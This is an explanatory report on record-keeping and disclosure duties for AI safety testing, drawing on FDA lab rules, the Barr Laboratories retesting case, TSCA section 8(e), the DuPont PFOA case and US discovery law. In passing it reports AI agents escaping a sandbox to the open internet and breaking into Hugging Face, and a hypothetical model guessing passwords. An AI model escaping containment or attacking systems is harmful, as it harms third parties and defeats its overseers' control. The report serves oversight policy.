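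AI developers could avoid some of this work, because their test logs are much more uniform than the contents of a suspect's phone. Software can label each run with its date, checkpoint, script and number of prompts, which would produce a basic schedule without anyone writing descriptions. Heron's password test would then appear as forty prompts to a particular checkpoint, even if the researcher had forgotten it.

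Finding the important results is harder. The electronic screening in North Carolina missed 75 defendants, and OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack missed most of the ones a wider search later found. People could correct both searches because the underlying records still existed. A developer that uses software to pick out its significant tests would need to keep records of the others long enough for someone to check what the software missed.

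## Drug and chemical testing: duties set by type of study and by what is found

English police decide case by case whether material may be relevant. In US drug testing, by contrast, the record duty depends mainly on the type of study, and some early exploratory work is exempt. For industrial chemicals, US federal law bases the duty on what a study finds.

### Laboratory studies that the rules leave out

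Before a company gives a new drug to people, it tests the drug's safety on animals and cells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these studies under rules known as Good Laboratory Practice. A study director signs a protocol at the start and the final report at the end, and a quality assurance unit that excludes the study director checks the work. The rules count worksheets, memoranda and notes as raw data if someone would need them to reconstruct the report.

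The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) leaves out "basic exploratory studies" of whether a substance might be useful. A comparison published by the FDA shows that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, draw the line in slightly different places:

| Rules | Studies covered | Studies left out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Laboratory experiments to determine a product's safety | Basic exploratory studies of its potential usefulness, or of its physical or chemical characteristics |
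| EPA | Experiments to determine or help predict a substance's effects and other characteristics | Basic exploratory studies of whether a substance or a test method has any potential usefulness |
| OECD | Experiments on a substance's properties or safety that are meant for submission to regulators | Anything not meant for submission |

The OECD's wording suggests the reason for the exemption. Regulators rely on safety studies to decide whether to approve a product, so they need to be able to check them. An early screening test usually helps only the company, which may try thousands of compounds and abandon nearly all of them. Requiring a signed protocol for each test would cost a great deal and protect few people, since hardly anyone will take the abandoned compounds.

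The FDA's version of this exemption is narrower than it sounds, because it depends on what a study is meant to find out, not on how informal it is. If the same rule applied to AI, a researcher could skip the paperwork when checking whether Heron might be good at summarising contracts. Her twenty-line script about guessing passwords would not be exempt, because it concerns safety. Under the EPA's version, Heron's company could also claim the exemption for its first persuasion evaluation by describing it as a trial of the test method.

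### Trials that the public registry leaves out

Drug trials in people usually go through three phases before approval. Phase 1 trials typically give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Later phases test whether it works. A 2007 federal law requires companies to register most controlled drug trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, but exempts phase 1. (A trial that combines phases 1 and 2 isn't exempt.)

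Defenders of the exemption usually argue that phase 1 trials provide little evidence of whether a treatment works, and that registering them would show competitors what a company is developing. The first argument is weaker when it comes to safety, because a company about to test a similar drug could learn from a bad reaction in another company's volunteers. But the exemption applies only to the public registry, so companies must still tell the FDA about a phase 1 trial before it starts and report serious, unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused.

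Registration requires researchers to name a primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment, before they publish. Without registration, they can measure several outcomes and present the most favorable as the one the trial was meant to test. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

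| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

If nothing had really changed, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. The best evidence that registration contributed to the change is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, those trials could have reported a success.

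Kaplan and Irvin also checked other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% afterwards), so new drugs are unlikely to have looked worse because researchers had begun comparing them with effective older drugs. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely explanation, because institute-funded trials of this size are nearly always published.

However, all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change.

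Another difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials in their table had received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. Registration may have stopped those researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have influenced their original plans. Also, 8% isn't necessarily a normal success rate for large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials from different areas of medicine, of which 33, or 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

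Registration would suit the planned part of AI testing. A developer could publish the method and danger threshold of its persuasion evaluation before the first run, so outsiders would know to expect a result. Registration would not help with exploratory testing, because those tests are not planned in advance.

### Barr Laboratories and the three-test rule

When a drug is in production, the factory tests each batch before release. These are formal tests with set methods and pass marks, but a company can still avoid a bad result by treating the first test as a mistake and testing again. BioPharm International describes the worst version, in which a manufacturer keeps testing a batch until one sample passes, then releases it on that result alone. The industry calls this "testing into compliance".

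The leading case is *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. Barr made generic drugs at two sites, in New Jersey and New York. FDA inspectors had criticised its testing since at least 1989, and in February 1992 they listed 75 problems at one site and 47 at the other. The government asked Judge Alfred Wolin to order Barr to stop selling some of its drugs and to recall others.

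The government and Barr disagreed about what counts as a failure. The government argued that a batch fails whenever a single result falls outside the specification, unless the company can show that the result was invalid. Barr argued that a batch fails only if further tests confirm the bad result. Wolin rejected the government's view as extreme, because one bad tablet in a million would make a batch fail. He sorted bad results by cause into laboratory errors, worker mistakes or machine faults in the factory, and flaws in the manufacturing process. Only the last two count as batch failures, and a company can't tell which kind of bad result it has without investigating.

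Barr's rule for chemical tests was also inadequate. If a sample failed and a quick check of the laboratory found no explanation, two more analysts tested the same sample. If both new results passed, Barr averaged them with the original failure and released the batch if the average passed too.

This raised the chance of release much less than unlimited retesting would. Suppose a batch is on the borderline, so that it is equally likely to pass or fail each test. It passes the first test half the time. A failure followed by two passes happens one time in eight, so Barr's rule raises the chance of release from 50% to at most 62.5%. With unlimited retests, the batch is almost certain to pass eventually.

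The rule was still unsound. If the specification is 90% to 110% of the labelled dose and the three results are 89%, 91% and 91%, the average is just over 90% and Barr could release the batch, even though the test may not be precise enough to distinguish 89% from 91%. Wolin held that a company must base the amount of retesting on the history of the product and the batch, and that its written procedure must set a point at which testing stops. He would not let companies release a batch that had failed its test and retests merely because a fresh sample passed.

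Barr was also selective when it used studies of past batches to show that its manufacturing processes were reliable. It used to leave out initial bad results once a retest had passed. Wolin ruled that a company must include such results unless an investigation has traced them to a mistake by an analyst or operator, and that it must explain any batch missing from the series. The government also accused Barr of recording test data on scrap paper. Wolin called this practice "highly irregular and inappropriate", even if someone later copies the figures into a notebook.

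The judge ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had validated how it made them, and put conditions on the sale of another 15. He also ordered recalls of batches that Barr had released only because a new sample passed. But he refused to close the company even temporarily, because it had greatly improved its practices under threat of the lawsuit. A later consent order required Barr to tell the FDA about every out-of-specification result on the suspended products that it reintroduced, including any it thought were laboratory errors, according to Pink Sheet's *BARR LABS OUT-OF-SPEC TEST RESULTS FOR ALL REINTRODUCED PRODUCTS MUST BE REPORTED*.

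BioPharm International argues that "peculiar judicial conclusions" in the case, and the FDA's later actions, turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one. It still considers testing into compliance the most significant abuse of statistics in this area.

### Before a laboratory may disregard a failed result

FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes how to handle a failed test result. The guidance is not binding, but the regulations behind it require companies to investigate such results and keep complete records. For example, if a drug must contain 90% to 110% of its labelled dose, a first test result of 89.5% is a failure.

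1. The analyst keeps the tested solution and tells a supervisor. If the analyst had noticed an obvious mistake during the test, such as a spill, the right response was to record it immediately and stop. Finishing the test would have allowed the laboratory to see the result before deciding whether the spill mattered.
2. The supervisor goes over the method with the analyst and checks the raw data, calculations, instruments and reference solutions. The laboratory then tests any theory about what went wrong. If it suspects a brief instrument fault, for example, it can run the same solution again.
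3. If there is clear evidence of a laboratory error, the laboratory invalidates the result and a retest replaces it. The original data stay on file with a signed and dated explanation.
4. If there is no such evidence, the company's quality unit, which has the power to reject a batch, leads a full investigation. It reviews how the factory made the batch, whether the problem has happened before and whether other batches could be affected.
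5. The laboratory may retest the original sample, often with a different analyst. A written procedure must already have set the maximum number of retests, and the laboratory should not change that number after seeing the results.
6. The quality unit receives every result separately, including the failures, and decides whether to release the batch.

In the FDA's version of this example, seven retests all give between 98.8% and 99.1%, and neither the laboratory nor the factory finds anything wrong. The quality unit may then release the batch, but only after weighing the 89.5% result against the other evidence, and that result stays in the record. A laboratory may exclude a result only if it has documented a specific event in the test that can reasonably explain it.

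The quality unit needs the separate results because an average can hide how widely they vary. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, and so do results of 80, 85 and 105. The first set suggests a slightly weak batch, while the second suggests that the test may be unreliable.

Heron's company had a good reason to discard its first persuasion run, because the broken grader was a specific error that anyone with the records can check. Under the FDA's approach, the company would still have to keep the run and a note of the error.

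The later decision to call the run a pilot, after it produced a dangerous score, would be harder to defend. The team's complaint that the simulated audience was too gullible applies to the whole method, and nothing went wrong in that run specifically. If the complaint is right, it also casts doubt on every other score from the same audience, including any the company has already used to compare Heron with earlier models, so discarding only the unwelcome score would be testing into compliance.

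### Real samples in trial runs

Drug laboratories often use chromatography, which separates a mixture so that an instrument can measure its ingredients. Before the official test, analysts inject a standard solution to check that the instrument is working. Some laboratories have used these preliminary runs to test the actual drug. They learn the unofficial result before anything enters the official record, and go on to the official test if it's good.

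Brennan (2019), in *FDA Adds New Q&As to Lab Controls Section of CGMP Guidance*, reports that the FDA never considers such trial injections appropriate. The agency had sent warning letters to companies that made them and stored the data separately from the reported results.

FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) applies the same rule whatever the laboratory calls the run. (CGMP, or current good manufacturing practice, is the FDA's name for its rules on making drugs.) Analysts should normally check the instrument with a standard solution. If they use a real sample, its properties must already be well known, and it must come from a different batch than the one they are about to test. This lets them check that the equipment works without learning the test result in advance.

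Several other rules in the guidance make unofficial results harder to hide:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Software saves the data after each injection, including aborted ones | Stopping a run that is going badly and leaving no trace |
| A secure log records who created, changed or deleted data, and when | Quietly replacing a result |
| Each person who can change data has a separate login | Blaming an unknown colleague |
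| People responsible for the content of records can't also administer the computer system | Changing the clock, the settings or the files |

FDA inspectors can see all records that the manufacturing rules require, which can include emails, such as one authorising the release of a batch. The FDA also routinely asks for records that a company made for another purpose if they contain relevant information.

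An AI developer could do something very similar to a trial injection. Before the official persuasion evaluation, a team member could run it on the release version "just to check the script", see a bad score and adjust the prompts. A rule based on the FDA's would count every run of that evaluation on the release version, whatever the team called it. The team could still debug the script on an older checkpoint whose scores it already knows.

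That rule would occasionally be too strict, since some bugs appear only with the new model. In those cases, the developer could keep the faulty run and explain the bug, as a drug laboratory must do with an aborted injection.

### Reporting what a study finds

The Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers most industrial chemicals, sets duties by what is found. Under section 8(e), a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty took effect on 1 January 1977. "Immediately" meant within 15 working days until an EPA notice in the Federal Register (2003) extended the period to 30 calendar days.

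EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991) tells companies to consider how serious an effect is and how likely it is to occur when deciding whether to report it. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure they need. For cancer or birth defects, it is enough that the chemical is in commerce, which includes chemicals still in research and development. The chemical's benefits are not a factor.

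The guide expressly includes preliminary observations, draft reports and things someone says in a meeting or over the phone. For example, a company might give a new solvent to a few pregnant rats to choose doses for a larger study. If several litters have the same rare defect, the company can't wait for the larger study before reporting it. The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive, but it should link the defect to the solvent. If the rats had also received another chemical known to cause the defect, the link would be much weaker.

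A company doesn't have to tell the EPA about a study that has already appeared in a scientific journal, or one that merely confirms a well-established effect. But if the study finds the same effect at a lower dose, the company should report it. Computer modelling alone is usually not enough to require a report.

The EPA considers a company to have obtained information as soon as any employee who can appreciate its significance obtains it. The agency also counts what a prudent person in the same job would be expected to know. Companies don't have to look for risks, but "negligence or the intentional avoidance of information" is no excuse for not knowing about them.

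Employees who understand a finding must report it themselves unless the company has a proper internal reporting procedure. Under that procedure, the company must tell employees what to report, how to report it, and what the penalties are for failing to. It must then tell them whether it informed the EPA and, if it did not, remind them of their legally protected right to tell the EPA themselves. A Heron researcher in the same position would know whether her password result had gone further than her manager.

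However, Section 8(e) sets few requirements for capturing or retaining records. A company that reports a finding on time has met the reporting duty even if it later loses the laboratory notes.

### DuPont and PFOA

The best-known case under section 8(e) concerned PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 DuPont learned from 3M, its supplier, that PFOA might cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont then tested the blood of pregnant workers. According to the EPA, the results showed that at least one had passed PFOA to her fetus. The EPA also alleged that DuPont had detected PFOA in local drinking water by the mid-1980s, and knew by 1991 that the level was above its own safety guideline for the community.

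The EPA first received the 1981 blood results in 2001, from a lawyer for people living near the plant. The agency filed a complaint against DuPont in 2004. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a penalty of $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. It was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained. The settlement covered eight alleged violations, most of them under section 8(e).

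The blood tests were close to exploratory testing, since DuPont ran them on only a few women to follow up a worrying report. Lawyers could have argued about whether the tests counted as a study under a rule like the FDA's, but that didn't matter under section 8(e), and the argument was about what the results meant.

That argument had some merit. The blood tests showed only exposure, while the signs of injury came from the rat study and the workers' babies. Nathaniel Rich reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2016 that, of seven births among the pregnant workers, two babies had eye defects. Seven births are too few to prove that PFOA was responsible, but section 8(e) doesn't require proof. Under the EPA's 1991 guide, previously unknown and significant human exposure may also be reportable if the chemical is already suspected of causing serious harm. DuPont maintained that it had not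 broken the law, and the case was settled, so no court decided how much evidence was enough.

The case also shows the main weakness of a reporting duty triggered by what a test finds. DuPont recorded the results and kept them for twenty years, but it alone decided whether they were serious enough to report. The EPA had no list of the company's tests and no reason to ask about this one, and the results came out because other people sued.

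### The audit programme of the 1990s

Many companies besides DuPont had unreported results. In February 1991 the EPA offered them a fixed penalty for each late study, up to $1 million per company, if they voluntarily searched their files and handed over what they should already have reported.

Under the programme, more than a hundred companies submitted over 10,000 studies and reports and paid more than $20 million in penalties, or roughly $2,000 per study. They had been required to report for 14 years. As with DuPont, the companies had the records but had not sent them to the EPA.

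Some of the 10,000 studies may never have been reportable, so the total is not a count of serious dangers that companies had hidden. Because penalties were capped, a company that had reached its limit could add doubtful cases at no extra cost, while leaving them out might lead to a larger fine later. But the cap probably made companies much more willing to search, because they knew the most that a bad discovery could cost them.

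The EPA had planned a second phase for evidence of chemicals in soil, water and air, but it never took place. Companies asked what counted as "widespread" contamination, and the agency found that its guidance needed work. It suspended the relevant parts in June 1991 and proposed new wording in 1993. Forty-nine companies and industry groups commented, asking for as many "bright lines" as possible. According to the Federal Register, the EPA ended the programme in 1996 and did not publish the final wording for this part of the content trigger until 2003, twelve years after the suspension.

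### How the two approaches compare

| | Duty set by type of study | Content trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Staff usually know before they start whether the rules apply | Staff must judge the finding after they see it |
| Easiest way to evade it | Call the study exploratory, or run it unofficially first | Decide that the finding isn't serious enough |
| Burden | Every covered study, whatever it finds | Each serious finding, plus the time spent deciding which findings are serious |

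The EPA estimated in 2003 that a first report under section 8(e) takes an average of 27 hours and a follow-up takes five. That is little work for a finding about birth defects, but it would be absurd to require it for every unexpected answer from a chatbot. A reporting duty triggered by what a test finds is practical only if most findings fall well below the threshold. Keeping the full records of a formal study also takes time, but the laboratory can plan for it.

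Rules based on the type of study can miss a dangerous result from an exempt test. A duty triggered by what a test finds covers that result, but it doesn't help an outsider learn how many times a company ran a test before it passed, because no single run may be alarming enough to report. A company might also avoid running a test if it would have to report the result.

Regulators can base duties on both the type of study and what it finds. A drug company must follow the full laboratory procedure for each batch. It must also alert the FDA within three working days if a batch already on sale fails its specification, unless it can show in that time that the result is invalid.

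### Where AI testing fits badly

The FDA's procedure relies on an official specification, such as 90% to 110% of the labelled dose, and a test method already shown to be accurate. These let a drug laboratory determine whether a result has failed. AI developers mostly lack both, and for most AI tests nobody outside the company has set a pass mark. Three password guesses in forty prompts might be a serious warning or a quirk of the wording, and there is no official standard for deciding which.

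AI developers also change their test methods more often than drug companies, which must keep a test stable long enough to validate it. Developers regularly improve their prompts, graders and tools, and a better method can legitimately give a very different score.

An AI developer can repeat a disputed test on exactly the same model as many times as it likes, because a saved checkpoint doesn't change. A laboratory can't always do this, because each test uses up part of its sample and the rest may deteriorate. Repeated tests of a model may still produce different answers, because models usually generate text partly at random.

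Biological tests are a closer comparison to AI testing than chemical tests are. In the Barr case, Wolin accepted that tests using living microorganisms vary a great deal, and he allowed more retesting, averaging and statistical checks for unusual results than for chemical tests. But he did not let Barr go back to ignoring its first bad results. AI developers could likewise run a test many times and report the average, if they set the number of runs beforehand and keep every score.

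A reporting duty triggered by what a test finds requires some agreement about which findings are serious, though not a pass mark for each test. For section 8(e), the EPA could start with cancer, birth defects and death. AI developers and regulators agree on some of the worst outcomes, such as help with biological weapons, but they agree much less on which early signs predict them. An AI version of section 8(e) would need its own list of reportable findings.

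A similar rule for AI would also need to treat simulations differently. The EPA can usually set aside a computer model of exposure because companies also have measurements from animals, workers or rivers. AI developers use simulated people and computer systems to test much of what worries them most, because a real test could cause the harm they are trying to prevent. If simulated results never counted, many of the most serious findings would go unreported until the model had harmed someone.

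## Civil lawsuits: preservation, discovery and privileged testing

In the United States, a company's general duty to preserve evidence starts with the dispute, so the company often doesn't know when it runs a test which records it will have to keep. A drug laboratory knows this before it starts a study. Once the duty to preserve evidence starts, it covers records of informal tests as well as planned ones.

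### What the other side can demand

Before a US civil trial, each side can make the other hand over evidence, in a process called discovery. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. It can request documents and data, send written questions, and question witnesses under oath in depositions. It can also depose a company, which must choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person to answer.

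Suppose Heron, after release, gets into a woman's bank account by guessing her password, and she sues the developer. Her lawyers can ask for every test of whether Heron guesses passwords. If the researcher saved her forty prompts from the third week of training, the company must produce them along with any planned evaluation. The company could object that searching four months of transcripts would cost more than the claim is worth, and a judge would weigh that cost against the importance of the evidence. An objection that the script was only exploratory would fail.

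Even a diary can be subject to discovery. In March 2026, a court ordered OpenAI to give portions of its president's diary to newspapers and authors suing it over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Discovery generally covers only records that exist, although a company's staff must answer questions about what they remember. Courts have occasionally required companies to start keeping records. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for file-sharers, to start saving user data that had previously passed only through its servers' temporary memory. But that order applied during a lawsuit, and no general discovery rule requires a company to log its tests before one.

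### When the duty to preserve begins

A party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. The duty comes from court decisions, and the federal rule on lost electronic records leaves it in place, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains. A company usually responds with a legal hold, an internal order to stop deleting material that may matter to the case. Its lawyers identify the people and systems that have such material, tell those people to keep it, switch off automatic deletion and check that everyone has complied.

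Before that point, routine deletion is usually lawful unless a statute, contract or regulator requires the company to keep the material. Companies can have legitimate reasons to delete old files, such as storage costs, privacy and the risk of theft.

Suppose Heron's server deletes its logs after 30 days. A researcher tests password guessing on 1 March, and the server deletes the log on 31 March. She repeats the test on 1 June. On 10 June the bank customer's lawyer writes to demand compensation. The company has done nothing wrong by losing the March log, but it must save the June one before the server deletes it on 1 July. The March log might have been more valuable evidence, because it would have shown what the company knew before it released the model.

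It is harder to say when a developer should expect a lawsuit over a frontier model. Courts usually look for signs of a particular dispute, and knowing that a product might hurt someone is not enough. Otherwise every carmaker would have to keep all its test records indefinitely. But frontier developers publish warnings that their products could assist cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon, and a plaintiff could still argue that a company that predicts such harm must also expect to be sued for it.

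One court did accept a much earlier starting point. In *Phillip M. Adams & Associates v. Dell* (2009), a federal magistrate judge in Utah ruled that ASUS, a computer maker, should have expected litigation over faulty floppy-disk controllers by about 2000. Nobody had threatened to sue ASUS, but Toshiba had settled a class action over similar faults for $2.1 billion, and the whole industry knew about it. Many lawyers thought the ruling went too far.

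For Heron's developer, the answer might change as follows:

| What the company knows | Must it stop deleting related test records? |
|---|---|
| Criminals could misuse AI models | Almost certainly not |
| Heron guessed passwords in an internal test | Probably not, without some sign of a dispute |
| People are suing other developers because their models guessed passwords | Disputed |
| A customer reports that Heron broke into her account | Probably |
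| Her lawyer demands compensation | Yes |

The incidents at OpenAI fall at different points in this table. Once the company knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it could identify a victim and had strong reason to expect legal action. The case for a duty to preserve records is weaker for late May 2026, when staff saw models reach the open internet from their sandbox but had not connected this with harm to anyone. A company with a 30-day deletion schedule could lawfully have deleted the May logs before the attack began in July.

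### What a court can do about lost records

Federal courts used to disagree about whether a party that lost evidence carelessly deserved the same punishment as one that destroyed it dishonestly. Some let juries assume that evidence lost through negligence would have hurt the party that lost it. An amendment to Rule 37(e) ended this practice for electronic records in December 2015, according to the *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The committee that drafted the amendment was also worried that companies were spending too much on keeping data for fear of sanctions, according to its notes, which e-Discovery Team reproduces.

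A judge now goes through these steps:

1. Decide whether the party should have kept the records because it was in a lawsuit or should have anticipated one.
2. Decide whether it lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps. The rule doesn't demand perfection.
3. Check whether the parties can restore the records or replace them through more discovery. If they can, Rule 37(e) provides no sanction.
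4. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, order whatever is necessary to cure that harm, but no more. The judge might let the jury hear evidence about the deletion, for instance.
5. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the records, consider the harshest sanctions. The judge may presume that the records were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the party that lost them.

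If an engineer at Heron's company forgot to switch off the 30-day deletion, the judge could not go past step 4. If a manager left it running to keep the June log from the customer's lawyers, the judge could go to step 5. Managers rarely write such reasons down, so lawyers usually have to prove intent from circumstantial evidence. This civil rule is still stricter than the constitutional rule in criminal cases, under which a careless loss of potentially useful evidence has no consequence.

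The drafting committee noted that a company may break a regulator's retention rule without having had a duty to preserve the same records for a particular lawsuit. A future law requiring developers to keep their test logs would therefore need its own penalties.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google's internal chat program deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned on chat history. Epic Games sued Google in 2020 over its app store rules. Google told employees under a legal hold to preserve relevant chats but left automatic deletion running, so each employee had to decide which chats were relevant.

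Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the plaintiffs had not explained why the chats would contain anything missing from its enormous collection of emails, contracts and presentations. Edelman collects these filings in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*.

Judge James Donato rejected the defence in March 2023. According to The Verge's *Here’s what the Epic v. Google judge says he already decided* (2023), he found that employees had discussed substantive business in chats, that Google could have kept the history on by default, and that it had never checked what employees were saving. In some of the surviving chats, employees suggested switching the history off before discussing sensitive subjects. Google had also assured the court that it was taking appropriate steps to preserve evidence. Donato concluded that Google had intended to keep the chats from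 the other side, which made the harshest sanctions available.

Judge Donato chose one of the milder sanctions. He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for the dispute over the chats, and at the trial he told jurors that they could, but did not have to, infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google. In December 2023 the jury found for Epic on every claim. Juries don't give reasons, and Epic had plenty of other evidence, so nobody can say how much the missing chats contributed to the verdict.

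The US government complained about the same practice in its case over Google's search business. The Justice Department argued that a company can't decide what to preserve based on its own "subjective, unilateral determination" of which categories the other side should see. Google had decided that chats with the history off were less likely to be substantive. After the government asked for sanctions, Google gave the government nearly 20,000 chats, some of which Google had already given to Epic's side.

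| Case | What the judge concluded about the chats | Sanction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Epic v. Google* (2023) | Google intended to deprive the plaintiffs of them | Legal fees, and jurors could infer that the chats were unfavourable | Google lost |
| *United States v. Google*, on search (2024) | Judge Amit Mehta criticised "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail" but said sanctions would not change his view of liability | None | Google lost on the main claims |
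| *United States v. Google*, on advertising technology (2025) | Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable" but that she could decide the case on the surviving evidence | None | Google lost on most claims |

One of the three courts imposed a sanction, though all three judges strongly disapproved of what Google had done. In the two government cases, other documents were enough to establish liability. A plaintiff whose only good evidence was in the deleted messages may not be able to show that anything important is missing.

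An AI developer would run a similar risk if it told red-teamers under a legal hold to save the important transcripts and let software delete the rest. The red-teamers might save only the attacks that worked, as Heron's did. Turning off automatic deletion for everyone under the hold would avoid relying on their judgement.

### Red-teaming through lawyers

Some test records never reach the other side because a lawyer was involved. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they anticipate litigation. A court can order a party to hand over factual work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Lawyers' opinions and mental impressions have much stronger protection.

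Neither doctrine makes the facts secret. If Heron guessed three passwords in forty attempts, the researcher must say so when asked under oath, even if she reported it only to the company's lawyer.

*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* (Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke) explains how a developer could put its red-teaming under privilege. Outside lawyers would hire the testers and direct the work. The contract would state that its purpose was legal advice, reports would connect each finding to a legal risk, and only people who needed the results would see them. A separate team would test the model's general performance for business reasons, without privilege.

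Eichen and colleagues, who worked at a law firm that specialised in AI, take this two-track approach from litigation over a data breach at the US retailer Target. Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another under outside lawyers, and the court protected the second. They thought privilege would probably apply to red-teaming organised the same way, but no court had directly ruled on the question when they wrote.

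The best argument for testing under privilege is that it makes testing more candid. Good red-teaming produces extensive records, and a plaintiff can use them to show that a company knew about a flaw and did too little. Testers who expect this may soften what they write, or managers may choose not to order the test. Under privilege, a tester can tell a lawyer plainly that the model helps people stalk their former partners and that the proposed fix won't work. This argument is plausible, but Eichen and colleagues offer no evidence of how much more testing companies do under privilege.

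Steps that protect privilege can make the testing less useful for safety. Sharing even part of a privileged report with a regulator may waive protection for the rest, so Eichen and colleagues say the safest course is to disclose nothing from the exercise to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure minimal and general. They also advise keeping the group that sees the results as small as possible. That group might include the engineers who have to repair a flaw but not the people testing the next model.

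Being able to ask about the facts is also less useful than it may seem. The customer's lawyer can ask the researcher whether Heron ever guessed a password in testing, but that helps only if the lawyer knows to ask and the researcher remembers a short test from months earlier. The privileged report would contain the prompts, the number of attempts and the exact version of the model. Tobacco companies put lawyers in control of sensitive research to keep this kind of detail privileged, and Meta has been accused of similar conduct.

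Privilege can hide a company's reasons for deleting data, as a dispute over two OpenAI datasets shows. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. OpenAI made two datasets from them, used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted them in mid-2022, before anyone had sued. After authors sued, OpenAI first told them that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". It later withdrew that statement and said that any reasons for the deletion were privileged.

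Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived its privilege. District judges can review magistrate judges' decisions, and in February 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein reversed this one in *Opinion & Order* (2026). Stein reasoned that saying a dataset was no longer in use reveals no legal advice, so OpenAI had not waived privilege over what its lawyers told it. The authors suing OpenAI can learn when it deleted the data and who took part in the decision, but not what the lawyers advised. OpenAI eventually recovered versions of the datasets, though the authors say these are incomplete.

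Courts are less willing to protect a report from discovery if the company would have needed it anyway. In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One. The bank had employed Mandiant, a security firm, for several years to respond to such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed an agreement for Mandiant to do essentially the same work on the same terms, but report to them. Capital One shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants.

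In 2020 a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing it, and the district judge agreed. Although a lawsuit was likely, the bank would have commissioned a very similar report without one. In 2021 another court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to produce a report on its own data breach. Clark Hill claimed to have had two tracks, as Target did, but the court found little evidence that the business investigation had existed.

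The same reasoning would expose most of an AI developer's red-teaming to discovery. A company that red-teams every model for safety before launch would have done so anyway, so involving a lawyer adds little protection. Testing that a regulator requires is also unlikely to be protected, because the official notes to the federal rules exclude material prepared under "public requirements unrelated to litigation" from work product. A narrower study, in which lawyers check whether a model's answers copy particular books, would have a much stronger claim to protection.

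Claiming work product protection also makes it harder for a company to justify deleting the results. The protection applies only if the company anticipated litigation when it made the material, and the duty to preserve begins once a company anticipates litigation. Federal courts in New Jersey and New York have refused to let companies claim that they anticipated a lawsuit for one purpose but not the other. If Heron's developer labels its March test as work product, it will struggle to explain why its server was still deleting related logs in April.

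### Unsuccessful prompts in Tremblay v. OpenAI

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the first well-known dispute over AI test results under these rules, authors claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their complaint included prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise the books, together with its accurate summaries. OpenAI requested all the prompts and outputs from the authors' testing, including any that did not support their claims, according to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026).

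The failed attempts could have been informative. If ChatGPT summarised a book accurately in nine of ten attempts, it probably had detailed information about the book. If the lawyers needed 500 attempts to get one good summary, the example in the complaint would look much weaker.

In June 2024 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors suing OpenAI to produce all their test results and account settings. He treated the prompts and outputs as factual work product but found that the authors had waived its protection (Ritti, 2024, *OpenAI denied pre-suit ChatGPT prompts, outputs by authors’ counsel*). Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock (2024), in *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs’ Cherry-Picking*, saw the order as a significant setback for plaintiffs who rely on selected tests.

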